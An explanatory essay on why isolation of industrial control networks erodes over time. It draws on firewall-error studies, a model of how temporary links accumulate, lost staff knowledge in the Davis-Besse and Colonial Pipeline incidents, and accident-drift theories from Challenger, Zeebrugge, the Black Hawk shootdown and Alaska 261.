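Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, studied whether longer and more complicated lists contain more mistakes. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 sets of rules from Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001 from companies in telecommunications, finance, energy and other fields. He defined complexity as:

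complexity = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

An object is a named computer or group of network addresses used in the rules, and an interface is one of the firewall's network connections. The last term is the number of pairs of networks that traffic could pass between. A firewall that joins the business network, the control network and a DMZ has three interfaces and three pairs. If the water works connects a supplier's network to a fourth interface, the number of pairs doubles to six.

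Wool then checked each set for 12 errors that broke widely accepted security practice. Nine of the errors appeared in more than half the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had rules that let any type of service into the network. More complex sets had more errors, with the number roughly equal to 1.5 plus the natural logarithm of the complexity. Every firewall with three or fewer errors had a complexity below 100, while the average was 1,121. But two sets with a complexity below 100 had at least six errors.

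Wool (2010) repeated the exercise in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* with 84 sets of rules from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls. He replaced his original measure because the two makers organise rules differently and he thought the measure gave too little weight to interfaces. For Check Point firewalls, the new measure multiplies the number of rules by the number of interfaces and adds the number of objects. For Cisco firewalls, it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50.

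He also used a new list of 36 errors that applied to both makers' firewalls. The expected number of errors was about 8 times the base-10 logarithm of a firewall's complexity, minus 10. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that allowed some group of computers to send any type of traffic to any destination.

Applied to an imaginary Check Point firewall at the water works, Wool's formulas give these results:

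| | Opening day | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 40 | 200 |
| Objects | 60 | 400 |
| Interfaces | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity, 2004 measure | 103 | 606 |
| Expected errors, out of 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Complexity, 2010 measure | 180 | 1,200 |
| Expected errors, out of 36 | 8 | 15 |

The expected number of errors grows much more slowly than the number of rules, partly because Wool counted each type of error once, however many rules contained it. He argued that an attacker needs only one way in, so ten bad rules are harder to fix than one but not much more dangerous. As a measure of isolation decay, his count therefore leaves out any new exception of a type the firewall already has.

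Wool concluded that administrators cannot manage complex rule sets effectively, and recommended a separate small firewall for each new network. His results are consistent with that conclusion, but a long rule set would contain more types of error than a short one even if administrators wrote every rule with the same care, because each rule is another chance for a mistake.

The samples also have weaknesses, most of which Wool acknowledged. The rule sets came from organisations that were willing to pay for an audit or auditing software, perhaps because they already suspected problems. Wool co-founded AlgoSec, which sells firewall-analysis software, so he had a commercial interest in showing that firewalls need analysis. He also studied corporate firewalls in general rather than those around control networks specifically, and his data are more than 20 years old.

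Wool looked at each set of rules only once, so he could not observe exceptions building up, and his best evidence about age is indirect. In the 2004 study, firewalls running newer software had 7.2 errors on average, compared with 9.6 for older versions, because Check Point had made the default settings safer. But he thought this mainly helped owners who wrote a new set of rules, because upgrading an existing firewall carried the old, insecure settings into the new version. The 2010 study found no improvement with newer software, since none of its 36 errors depended on those defaults. If the same happens at plants, replacing a firewall every five years won't remove exceptions unless somebody reviews the rules during the change.

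### A model of how links accumulate

A simple calculation can illustrate how the number of temporary links depends on how often people open them and how long they last. Suppose people open new links at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each link lasts 1/μ years on average. A plant that starts with none can expect to have this many after t years:

expected links = (λ/μ)(1 − e^(−μt))

The number of open links rises quickly at first because there are few to close. As links accumulate, more of them close each year, until closures balance openings at an average of λ/μ open links, where λ is the rate at which new links open and μ is the rate at which each open link closes. In the long run, the chance that no links are open at a given moment is e^(−λ/μ).

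| | New links a year | Average life | After 1 year | After 5 years | Long run | Long-run chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links left open | 2 | 5 years | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Half as many new links | 1 | 5 years | 0.9 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Links closed promptly | 2 | 1 month | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 85% |

Halving the average time a link stays in place would reduce the long-run number of links as much as halving the rate at which new ones are added. But the water works can't do much about how often its pumps fail at night, and it would have to refuse help in some real emergencies to halve the rate of new links. It could cut the time links stay in place by much more, from 60 months to one.

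These rates are invented, so ten links is not a forecast for a real plant. The model also assumes that links open independently and at a steady rate. The pandemic broke both assumptions, because many plants needed remote access in the same few weeks. A thorough audit, by contrast, would close many links at once.

Existing links can also change how often people open new ones. Once the pump specialist has permanent access, the works doesn't need to open another link for her at the next failure, so new links become less frequent. But a link can attract other users, as the dashboard's data copy attracted the maintenance planner, and each new user may need a new rule.

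A temporary link that has been open for more than a month is less likely to be closed than a new one, because the person who opened it has probably stopped paying attention to it. Suppose a water works opens 30 temporary links over 15 years, and each has a 90% chance of being closed after a month and otherwise stays open permanently. Closing 90% of links would be a good record by most standards, but the water works could still expect to end up with about three permanent links, and would have only a 4% chance of having none.

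The model also treats all links as equal. One desktop-sharing program with a shared password may be more dangerous than nine narrow rules that lead only to the DMZ, so even an accurate count of open links is a poor measure of risk.

An owner could estimate both rates for a real plant from the dates on which staff opened and closed each link. But the water works' log for the night of the pump failure records only that the specialist helped restart the pumps.

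## What is lost when the people who know the network leave?

The engineer who opened the emergency link at the water works knows what it is for, who uses it and that he meant to close it. If he retires next year, the firewall rule that allows the link will stay, but nobody at the works will be able to explain it. The same can happen to a link that somebody planned, approved and drew correctly on the network diagram.

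### What a network drawing leaves out

A network drawing shows the machines and the cables or radio links that join them. A detailed one adds network addresses and the traffic each firewall allows. Even a detailed drawing doesn't normally record why a connection exists, who asked for it or what would stop working without it.

Suppose a new engineer at the water works finds two firewall rules that each let a control-room server send readings to an address outside the company.

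| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| On the drawing | A line from the server to "external" | A line from the server to "external" |
| Who asked for it | The neighbouring town's water company | The firm that installed the filters |
| Purpose | Reports the level of a storage tank that the two towns share | Reported flow while the firm tested the filters |
| If somebody deletes it | The neighbouring town's pumps stop | Nothing |
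| Who knew this | An engineer who has retired | A contractor who left four years ago |

The new engineer can see only the first row. Watching the traffic may not help, because the server will keep sending flow readings to the filter firm until somebody turns that off. She could block each rule for an hour and wait for complaints, but the neighbouring town may run its pumps only at night. Unlike the engineer on call, who knew what he risked by deleting his own rule, she can't estimate the risk of deleting either rule, so she leaves both.

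The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, including CISA and the FBI, want owners to write down most of what is missing. In the NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which CISA (2025) announced on September 29, 2025, they ask for an approved business case for every connection, new or existing, and periodic reviews of whether the plant still needs it. The NCSC's follow-up guidance, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, lists what a business case should cover, including the connection's purpose and benefits, the risks the owner will accept, the damage an attacker could do through it, the outside services the plant would come to rely on, and the senior person responsible.

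The new engineer would probably have learned about the neighbouring town's pumps from a business case for the first rule. The second rule is harder because the agencies' list has no entry for the date a connection should end, so somebody would have to notice at a periodic review that the filter tests had finished.

### How the explanation gets lost

A retiring engineer can pass on only what he thinks to mention, and he may not think of a link that has worked without trouble for twelve years. Outsourcing can cause a more abrupt loss of knowledge about why the rules exist. If the water company hires a service firm to run its firewalls, the firm receives the list of rules and a contract to keep traffic flowing. The firm may not be paid to investigate old rules, and deleting one that is still needed could put it in breach of its contract.

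When a company sells a plant, the buyer gets the drawings and manuals, but the email in which an operations manager asked for a network link and explained why may stay on the seller's servers.

Sometimes the owner never had an explanation of the network. Many plants hire an integrator, a company that designs and assembles a control system from several makers' equipment. The integrator's engineers may understand the network better than the owner's staff do, but they move to another project when the contract ends. Their drawings may show the original design without the changes they made in the last weeks to get the system working. The UK NCSC and its partners urge integrators to provide full documentation freely, especially for "turn-key" systems, which arrive ready to run.

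Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. If only one person knows why a network link exists, that person has a 21% chance of still working at the plant after 15 years. If two people know, the chance that at least one remains is 37%, and with three it is 50%. These figures assume that people never forget and leave independently, but a sale, an outsourcing deal or the end of an integrator's contract can remove everyone who knows on the same day.

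Old equipment makes the loss more serious. The UK NCSC and its partners warn that once a manufacturer stops supporting a product, the owner has to maintain the specialised knowledge, either among its own staff or by paying contractors. A shortage of people with this knowledge also slows recovery after an attack.

### Decisions that start from the wrong drawing

A drawing can also become wrong when somebody changes the network without updating the drawing. Plants use a procedure called management of change to review and record changes, but people can bypass it, as the engineer on call did on the night of the pump failure.

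Imagine that in the works' third year, a contractor wants the filters to slow down whenever the pumps do. He links the filter building to the pump hall with a pair of radios and doesn't tell the person who keeps the drawings. In the sixth year, the filter supplier asks for remote log-in. The security manager checks the drawing, sees no link between the filters and the pumps, and approves the request, believing that an intruder could disturb only the filters. In the ninth year, a reviewer considers whether the pumps need their own firewall. According to the drawing, nobody outside the works can reach them, so she recommends spending the money elsewhere.

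The security manager and the reviewer both reasoned correctly from the drawing. But an intruder who steals the supplier's password can now reach the pumps by radio without passing through another firewall, and the works has two signed documents that imply this is impossible. An auditor who compares the documents may take their agreement as confirmation, although both depend on the same drawing.

The UK NCSC and its partners point out that an unsecured radio link can be part of the network's outer edge even if it is missing from the network diagrams.

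The agencies recommend looking for such links with passive monitoring, in which equipment listens to the network's traffic without adding to it. Owners can then compare the results with their drawings. Where the two differ, the UK NCSC advises owners to find out whether somebody planned the change, which may again depend on finding a person who remembers. Monitoring also detects only the traffic that passes the listening equipment, so a monitor in the control room could miss messages that travel straight from the filter building to the pump hall. Active scanning, which sends messages to devices and notes which ones answer, may find more, but it can freeze or crash old equipment.

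An inaccurate drawing is most dangerous during an attack. The agencies advise owners to plan how they would cut off their control systems, what each cut would affect and how they would reconnect afterwards. If the works followed a plan based on its drawing, staff might disconnect the pumps from the office and believe the pumps were safe while the radios still worked. Managers may know their drawings are out of date and still have reasons not to update them.

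### The consultant's line at Davis-Besse

On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm infected computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a line that bypassed the plant owner's firewall. Slammer spread by itself between machines that ran a Microsoft database program. The owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear, had linked the plant's network to its corporate network, which had a firewall between it and the outside. According to the NRC (2003), the firewall blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used.

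One of FirstEnergy's consultants, who supplied software that ran on a server, had a T1 line (a leased digital telephone line) that joined FirstEnergy's corporate network behind the firewall. When the Slammer worm infected a server at the consultant's company, it spread along this line into the corporate network and then to the plant. FirstEnergy installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks only afterwards.

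The worm's traffic slowed the plant's computers from the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the safety parameter display, which helps them monitor the plant's condition. It was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The control and protection functions kept working, and the plant had been offline since February 2002. OODA Loop (2003), summarising a SecurityFocus report, noted that the display had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect.

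Different people seem to have known different things about the network. The consultant knew about the line, and presumably somebody at FirstEnergy had agreed to it. Yet plant staff believed that a firewall protected their network, according to OODA Loop. In February 2002, eleven months before the infection, a security order from the NRC had alerted plant owners to outside connections that bypass their protection. FirstEnergy later found that its IT staff had handled the order without telling the plant's computer engineers how. The engineers also didn't know about a Microsoft patch, then six months old, that fixed the flaw Slammer exploited.

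Edward Markey (2003), a Massachusetts congressman, drew a harsher conclusion in a letter to the NRC's chairman. He wrote that the line had reportedly stayed in place because nobody told the plant engineers about the vulnerability, and he accused the IT staff of falsely claiming to have dealt with it. The NRC did not conclude as much. It did not report when the consultant installed the line, so the line may not have existed when the IT staff carried out the order. The line also ended at the corporate network, and the plant engineers may have had no authority there. If they had known about the line, though, they could have asked for a firewall at the boundary of their own network.

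The NRC's notice is strong evidence of how the worm got in, but it leaves the line's origin unclear. It names nobody who approved the connection and mentions no departures. FirstEnergy could have had the same problem even if every employee had stayed for 30 years, because the people responsible for the two networks had not shared what they knew. As one remedy, FirstEnergy required network staff to document all external connections to the internal network, which suggests it had no complete list before.

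### The old remote-access profile at Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, apparently lost track of a way into its business network. Hackers entered on April 29, 2021, through an account on the company's virtual private network (VPN), according to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*. An employee found a ransom note on a business system just before 5 a.m. on May 7.

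That June, Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the company believed the attackers had used an old VPN profile, a stored set of remote-access settings, that "was not intended to be in use" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He said that Colonial's staff "could not see" the profile and that penetration tests had not revealed it. The profile required only a password, which Blount described as complicated, whereas the company's normal remote access also required a security token. Investigators had not yet worked out how the attackers got the password.

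Blount did not explain why the hired testers missed a working entrance, but testers often work within limits that the owner sets, and an owner can't include a profile it doesn't know about. Senator Josh Hawley asked him why Colonial had not yet taken up the Transportation Security Administration's offer of a security review. Blount said the review probably would not have found the profile, since it worked like a questionnaire and the reviewers did not go into the system. He had an obvious interest in playing down the delay, but his reasoning is sound, because a company can't report a connection it has forgotten.

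The known intrusion reached only Colonial's business systems. By the date of the hearing, the company's investigators had not confirmed any evidence that the attackers had entered the control network. Colonial's own employees shut the pipeline down in about 15 minutes. In his written statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Blount said they wanted to keep the malware out of the control network and did not know at the time where the attack had started or how far it had spread. An accurate record of the links between the two networks would have shown them which paths to check, but not whether the attackers had used one.

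Blount did not say who created the profile, when, or whether that person still worked for Colonial. A departure could explain why nobody knew about it, but so could a move to a new remote-access system that left the old one running, as apparently happened with TeamViewer at Oldsmar. Blount testified under oath, but the investigation was unfinished, and overlooking the profile would reflect less badly on Colonial than knowing about it and doing nothing. His testimony is good evidence that a large company can have a remote-access route it doesn't know about, but it doesn't show that turnover was the cause.

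Staff who retire may also take with them the knowledge of how to run a plant by hand. During the shutdown, Colonial ran small parts of its pipeline manually, but its operations team thought repairing the computers would be quicker than doing this everywhere. Blount told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that many of the people who once operated such systems manually "are retiring or they are gone", and that Colonial was fortunate to have the last of that generation. A plant that loses these people may find it harder to disconnect a system, even if it understands every connection it has.

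### Recording what people know before they go

The UK NCSC and its partners recommend a record that combines equipment inventories, design documents, configuration files, monitoring results and staff interviews. Owners would check that each source is complete, recent, and consistent with the other sources and with their engineers' understanding. They would also keep earlier versions, so that a successor could see when a link appeared and who approved it. At Colonial, interviews would not have uncovered a VPN profile that nobody remembered, but reading the VPN's configuration might have.

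The agencies expect that where a plant has no management of change, the organisation's experts probably still know about changes that nobody wrote down. This may be true of a water works that has had the same two engineers since it opened. It is much less likely at a plant that has changed owners twice and outsourced its firewalls, which is also where a new engineer most needs the record. An owner with limited time would do well to start by recording what the people closest to retirement and the contractors about to finish their work know.

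Creating the record takes time, and the agencies present their principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. They suggest starting with the systems whose failure would do the most harm, those most exposed to the outside, and those with connections that let another company change settings. They also warn that the record would be valuable to an attacker for years, because plant equipment stays in service so long. Owners should therefore limit who can read it. This is sensible, but it also keeps technicians without access from noticing errors in the drawings.

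The 2025 guidance contains no figures on how many owners keep such a record or how often OT staff leave. SANS found that some owners were adopting AI or automation in case they ran short of staff, but this finding doesn't show how many people had left.

None of this evidence links staff turnover to the number of connections a plant has. Turnover could even reduce the number. An engineer who set up a convenient way to log in from home has a reason to keep it, but a successor may see only an unexplained risk and close it. A company buying a plant may also inspect its network before the sale and insist on a clean-up. Turnover might be expected to add connections because unexplained links are harder to remove, and that explanation would be fairly easy to test. Before an engineer leaves, the owner could count how many firewall rules someone on the staff can explain. A year later, the owner could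 count again and check which of the unexplained rules had been deleted.

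## Why do careful organisations let it happen?

Lost knowledge explains why people leave a link alone when they can't tell what it does. It doesn't explain the technicians at Hatch, who had found a two-way link to a nuclear plant's controls but had not yet corrected it, or the engineer at the water works, who knows exactly what his temporary rule allows. Accident researchers have long tried to explain how people who take safety seriously come to tolerate a weakness they could have removed. Their four best-known explanations draw on cases involving a space shuttle, a ferry, two helicopters and an airliner. None of these researchers was writing about computer networks, so the water works can illustrate their ideas but not confirm them.

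### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joint, the second as a backup. Engineers had found gas damage on O-rings after earlier flights.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) argued that nobody had broken a rule or knowingly risked lives. She rejected the explanation that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers' objections, which the official inquiry and the press had settled on, according to a summary by Psych Safety.

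She describes the sequence in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy*. When engineers first found erosion on the O-rings, they ran tests, thought they understood the cause and accepted it. The erosion returned after a few good launches, but the backup ring held each time. NASA waived its O-ring requirements, which made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. Even the worst erosion didn't cause a failure, so the engineers worked on the problem without rushing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that they used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and that the shuttle's safe returns seemed to prove the repairs worked. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

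This is normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. NASA departed from what the original design had led engineers to expect, but it did not break its rules, which allowed formal waivers. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as "objectively deviant" can become normal to people inside an organisation.

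Vaughan thought repetition alone didn't explain why the engineers' beliefs persisted. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she adds two conditions, a "culture of production" and "structural secrecy". Roughly, the organisation rewarded keeping to schedule, and its divisions stopped people from seeing information that others held.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam from the external tank hit its wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how NASA had redefined foam strikes as normal in much the same way. But Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the accident report that drew this comparison, so the second disaster is not an independent test of her theory.

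At the water works, the process might begin in the second year with an alarm, when an office computer tries to contact the control-side historian, which no office computer is allowed to do. The security engineer finds that a wrong setting sent a reporting program to the historian instead of to the historian's copy in the DMZ. The log-in failed and did no harm, and the engineer corrects the setting. Five months later a software update restores the wrong setting. He already knows the cause, so he signs a waiver until the supplier fixes the program. The next year two more office programs try to contact the historian, and he extends the waiver to "reporting traffic" so that the alarms stop distracting the operators. In the sixth year an intruder takes over the reporting server and starts guessing the historian's password, and the monitoring system files the attempts under the waiver.

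The engineer investigated the first alarm properly, but he mistakenly treated each refused log-in as evidence that the network was safe, when the password was the last barrier still working. NASA's engineers were similarly reassured by the backup ring.

### A safety boundary that nobody can see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, emphasised pressure more. He described work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. An organisation crosses the first when it spends so much that it fails economically, the second when it gives its staff an unacceptable workload, and the third when its work is no longer safe.

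Inside these boundaries, people have considerable freedom to try different ways of doing the job. Rasmussen compares the variation to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs, and staff find methods that take less effort. Both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. A manager can see the cost of a night shift in the accounts, and the operator knows how tiring it was, but neither has an instrument that shows how close the plant is to an accident.

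His main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions made at different times in different parts of the business. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers all reduced the ship's stability. The operators had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from Calais's, so the crew had to change its docking procedure while managers pressed for time. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time on a local problem, and none could easily see the combined effect. One person's ordinary slip was then enough to cause the accident, and Rasmussen thought that if somebody had prevented it, another slip would probably have caused the accident later.

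Plants with several layers of protection are especially prone to this. Rasmussen observes that a breach of one defence "has no immediate, visible effect", because the others still work. What one person can safely do therefore depends on whether other people have already weakened their own defences. He concludes that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time when pressure to cut costs dominates.

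The water works could lose three layers of protection in eight years:

| Year | Who decides | What they change | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IT department | Removes the firewall between the filters and the pumps to save a licence fee | An operator watches every remote session |
| 5 | Operations manager | Stops assigning an operator to watch remote sessions | The pump PLC requires a password |
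| 8 | Purchasing | Replaces the PLC with a cheaper model that has no password | A firewall protects the pumps |

The purchasing department is relying on a firewall that IT removed six years earlier. Each decision was reasonable if the other two layers were in place, and each saved money that somebody could record in a budget.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters while operating under the control of an Air Force radar aircraft.

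Scott Snook, a US Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire*. He called the process practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarises his explanation that local units adapt the rules to their own conditions and gradually break away from the central design. Snook also found that groups that depended on one another repeatedly failed to coordinate. A shortcut that works well within one unit can be dangerous when another unit still expects the written procedure.

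Suppose the water works requires its pump supplier to phone the control room before logging in. An operator switches the supplier's account on for the session and switches it off afterwards. One busy night an operator leaves the account on to save a second call. Nothing goes wrong, and the other shifts copy him. The supplier's engineers notice that the account always works, so they stop phoning. But the security manager, who wrote the procedure, still believes that everyone follows it. When he sees a session in the log, he assumes that an operator has just spoken to the caller. The operators no longer get calls, and assume that he is checking the log. If somebody steals the supplier's password and logs in, the manager and the operators will each have an innocent explanation for the session.

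### Longer intervals at Alaska Airlines

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* describes a process in which the written rules themselves change. He called it drift into failure, in which scarcity and competition slowly push an organisation towards the edge of what is safe. His example was Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000 after the screw and nut that set the angle of the horizontal stabiliser in its tail wore until the threads no longer held.

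When the aircraft's predecessor entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. After early reports of unexpected wear, it also recommended measuring the play between nut and screw every 3,600 hours. Both intervals grew:

| Year | Hours between greasings | Hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Early recommendations | 300–350 | 3,600 |
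| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Most of these changes came from revising the general maintenance schedule. The airline tied greasing to a routine inspection, so when planners scheduled the inspections further apart, the greasing interval grew too. By 1996 greasing was due every eight months, with no limit on flight hours.

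At the last wear check, in 1997, mechanics measured the play at 0.040 inches, exactly the maximum allowed. The rules didn't make clear whether to replace the parts, and the maintenance base had none in stock. Six days and several shift changes later, a second measurement gave a better result, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. Mechanics did not have to record the measurements, so nobody could see how fast the parts were wearing.

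Dekker attributes the drift partly to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure the time and money it saves by greasing less often, but it can't measure how much safety it has given up. Every safe landing seems to confirm the last decision, and the new interval becomes the starting point for the next. He says that nobody violated a rule in changing the wear checks, and that the regulator agreed to the changes.

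His account is persuasive about the direction of the changes but less so about their size. He calls them incremental, yet in 1985 the airline doubled its wear-check interval from 2,500 hours to 5,000, well past the manufacturer's recommendation. Later increases in the greasing interval ranged from 20% to almost 60%. Investigators also found no evidence of adequate greasing at the previous scheduled time, so the screw might have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. If mechanics skipped that job or did it badly, they also departed from the airline's own relaxed schedule.

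The water works could drift this way in its firewall reviews. The installer recommends reviewing the rules every three months. The reviews seldom find anything, so in the third year the security manager moves them to the six-monthly maintenance shutdown. In the sixth year the works changes to annual shutdowns, and the reviews move with them. In the ninth, the manager ties the reviews to upgrades of the firewall's software, which come about every 30 months, ten times the interval the installer recommended. An auditor checks each year that the reviews are on schedule, and always finds that they are, because each audit uses the schedule in force at the time.

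### Where the theories disagree

| | Do people know they are breaking a rule? | What does most of the work? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | They know about the anomaly, but have formally accepted it | Repetition without harm, in a culture that favours production | An outsider who still applies the original standard |
| Rasmussen | Often, and they may have good reasons | Pressure to save money and effort | Somebody who can see all the departments' decisions together |
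| Snook | They could, because the written procedure hasn't changed | Local convenience | Somebody who compares practice with procedure |
| Dekker | No, because the organisation has changed the rule | Scarcity and competition, with each success supporting the next step | Very few people, since even the regulator agreed |

The theories overlap, and Dekker draws on the other three, but an investigator at the water works would find different evidence under each. Vaughan's process would leave a folder of signed waivers, each resembling the previous one. Practical drift would leave a tidy procedure that nobody followed. Dekker's process would leave a series of approved revisions, and the investigator would have to find the first version to see how much had changed. Rasmussen's might leave nothing unusual in any one department's files.

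If repetition is the main reason isolation decays, people should keep a convenient connection once they have used it safely for a few months, even after conditions improve. If pressure is the main reason, they may give it up when the pressure eases. Kaspersky's figures on remote desktop access in 2020 fit the second pattern somewhat better, since most of the early increase disappeared within the year. But if security teams had approved that access and removed it as planned, neither explanation applies.

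### A simulation of Rasmussen's boundaries

Rasmussen drew his theory as a diagram. Morrison and Wears later turned it into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of feedback loops. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes that model and extends it to a shipping company whose managers work ashore while its crews are at sea.

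The model puts everything on one vertical scale, on which higher means safer. Its main variables are:

- the operating point, which is how safely the company currently works;
- the safety boundary, below which an accident happens, and whose position nobody knows in advance;
- the marginal safety boundary, which is the company's estimate of where danger begins, with some room for error;
- safety pressure, which pushes the operating point up, and efficiency pressure, which pushes it down;
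- excursions, which are temporary dips towards danger.

When an excursion crosses the marginal boundary without causing an accident, safety pressure rises and the company pulls back. But the company has also learned that it can operate at that level, so it lowers its estimate of where danger begins. Because danger now seems further away, safety pressure weakens and the operating point moves down. The efficiency boundary then moves down too, which increases the pressure to go lower still.

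An example with invented numbers shows how this can end in an accident. A company operates at 50, 10 points above the level of 40 where it believes danger begins. An accident would actually happen at 20. The company dips by 15 points to 35 and nothing happens, so it lowers its estimate of the danger level to 35 and settles 10 points above that, at 45. A second dip of 15 takes it to 30, and it settles at 40. A third takes it to 25, and it settles at 35. The fourth takes it to 20 and causes an accident, although it was no larger than the first.

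Morrison and Wears treated economic and workload limits as one boundary. Nizar and colleagues separated them, so that when managers demand more efficiency, overworked crews take shortcuts and the excursions get larger. They then compared managers who didn't know about the shortcuts with managers who did, running each version 100 times for each period:

| Simulated period | Average accidents, managers unaware | Average accidents, managers aware | Reduction |
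|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The one-year difference could be due to chance, because it is only about 1.7 times its standard error, the typical random variation in such a comparison. The 15-year difference is about 12 times its standard error, so within the model it is not due to chance.

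The totals also show that the simulated companies get worse early and then level off. After the first year, those with unaware managers have about 0.9 accidents a year in every period, and those with aware managers have a little over 0.5. They may level off because each accident pushes a company back towards safety. A plant that suffers no noticeable attack would get no such correction.

Nizar and colleagues built their simulation on the assumption that a company lowers its estimate of danger after a harmless excursion. The simulation shows that this assumption can produce drift, and that hidden shortcuts can make the drift more dangerous. Somebody would have to observe real companies to find out whether they behave this way, because Nizar and colleagues used no company data, chose the values of the variables on theoretical grounds and checked the model only with extreme scenarios.

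### Why an unwanted link gives no warning

A firewall rule that has been open for six years looks exactly as it did on the first day, so there is no wear to measure. By contrast, engineers at NASA could measure the damage to an O-ring, and mechanics at Alaska Airlines could measure the wear on a screw, though both groups misjudged what they found.

Safety organisations also learn from near misses. Cook and Rasmussen's *Going Solid* (2005) applies the boundary model to patient safety, and Nizar and colleagues cite it for the idea that a near miss occurs when work crosses the marginal boundary without an accident. A near miss scares people into being more careful for a while. At the water works, a stranger might find the pump specialist's desktop-sharing software, try three passwords and leave. The works would have come close to losing control of its pumps, but the staff would be no more careful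 afterwards because they wouldn't know it had happened.

An intruder may also stay hidden. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline entered its network eight days before an employee found the ransom note, and they left the note only because they wanted money. Somebody who wanted to copy drawings or keep access for later would have no reason to leave one. A plant manager may therefore honestly but wrongly report that the network has never been breached.

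Even a record with no break-ins is only weak evidence that a link is safe. Suppose the water works has had an open link for 15 years without a break-in, and would have noticed one. If the chance of a break-in were 18% a year, about one plant in twenty would still go 15 years without one. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. A pump wears out at a fairly steady rate, but attackers can ignore water systems for years and then hit many at once, as they did in July 2026.

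Attackers also choose which links to target. In a plant with ten links, an attempted break-in might have a 0.1% chance of success on each of nine links and a 20% chance on a forgotten tenth. If attempts were spread across the links at random, about 2% would succeed. An attacker who can try all ten and concentrate on the weakest has at least a 20% chance, and improving the nine good links would barely help. The links also may not be independent, since one stolen password opens every link that uses it.

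The contrast with safety is only partial. Rasmussen pointed out that weakened defences can go unnoticed in physical plants too, and networks do produce some warnings, such as the password-guessing attempts that Kaspersky blocked in 2020. But an owner may take a log of failed attempts as proof that the passwords work, much as NASA was reassured by the backup ring, and a forgotten modem produces no log that the owner will read.

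If normalization depends on a long period without visible harm, network isolation should be especially vulnerable to it. This is an inference from the theories, and nobody has measured whether organisations tolerate security weaknesses for longer than comparable safety weaknesses.

### Objections to drift theory

All four researchers started with a disaster and worked backwards. An investigator who knows that a screw failed will look for decisions about greasing it and find a series of them leading to the crash. The airline presumably changed many other maintenance intervals, and most of those changes harmed nobody. It is hard to tell how dangerous such changes usually are without comparing organisations that relaxed their standards and had accidents with similar ones that relaxed them and didn't.

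Dekker points out that hindsight makes flaws in an organisation's defences easy to find after a crash, and asks why nobody saw them as flaws at the time. That is a good argument against blaming the mechanics. But hindsight also helped him choose which decisions to link together as drift, so his reply doesn't fully answer the objection about hindsight.

One accident can also support several theories. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey chose the same shootdown as Snook to evaluate Leveson's new accident model. They attributed it to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. Both explanations fit, which suggests that a detailed account of one disaster is little help in choosing between them.

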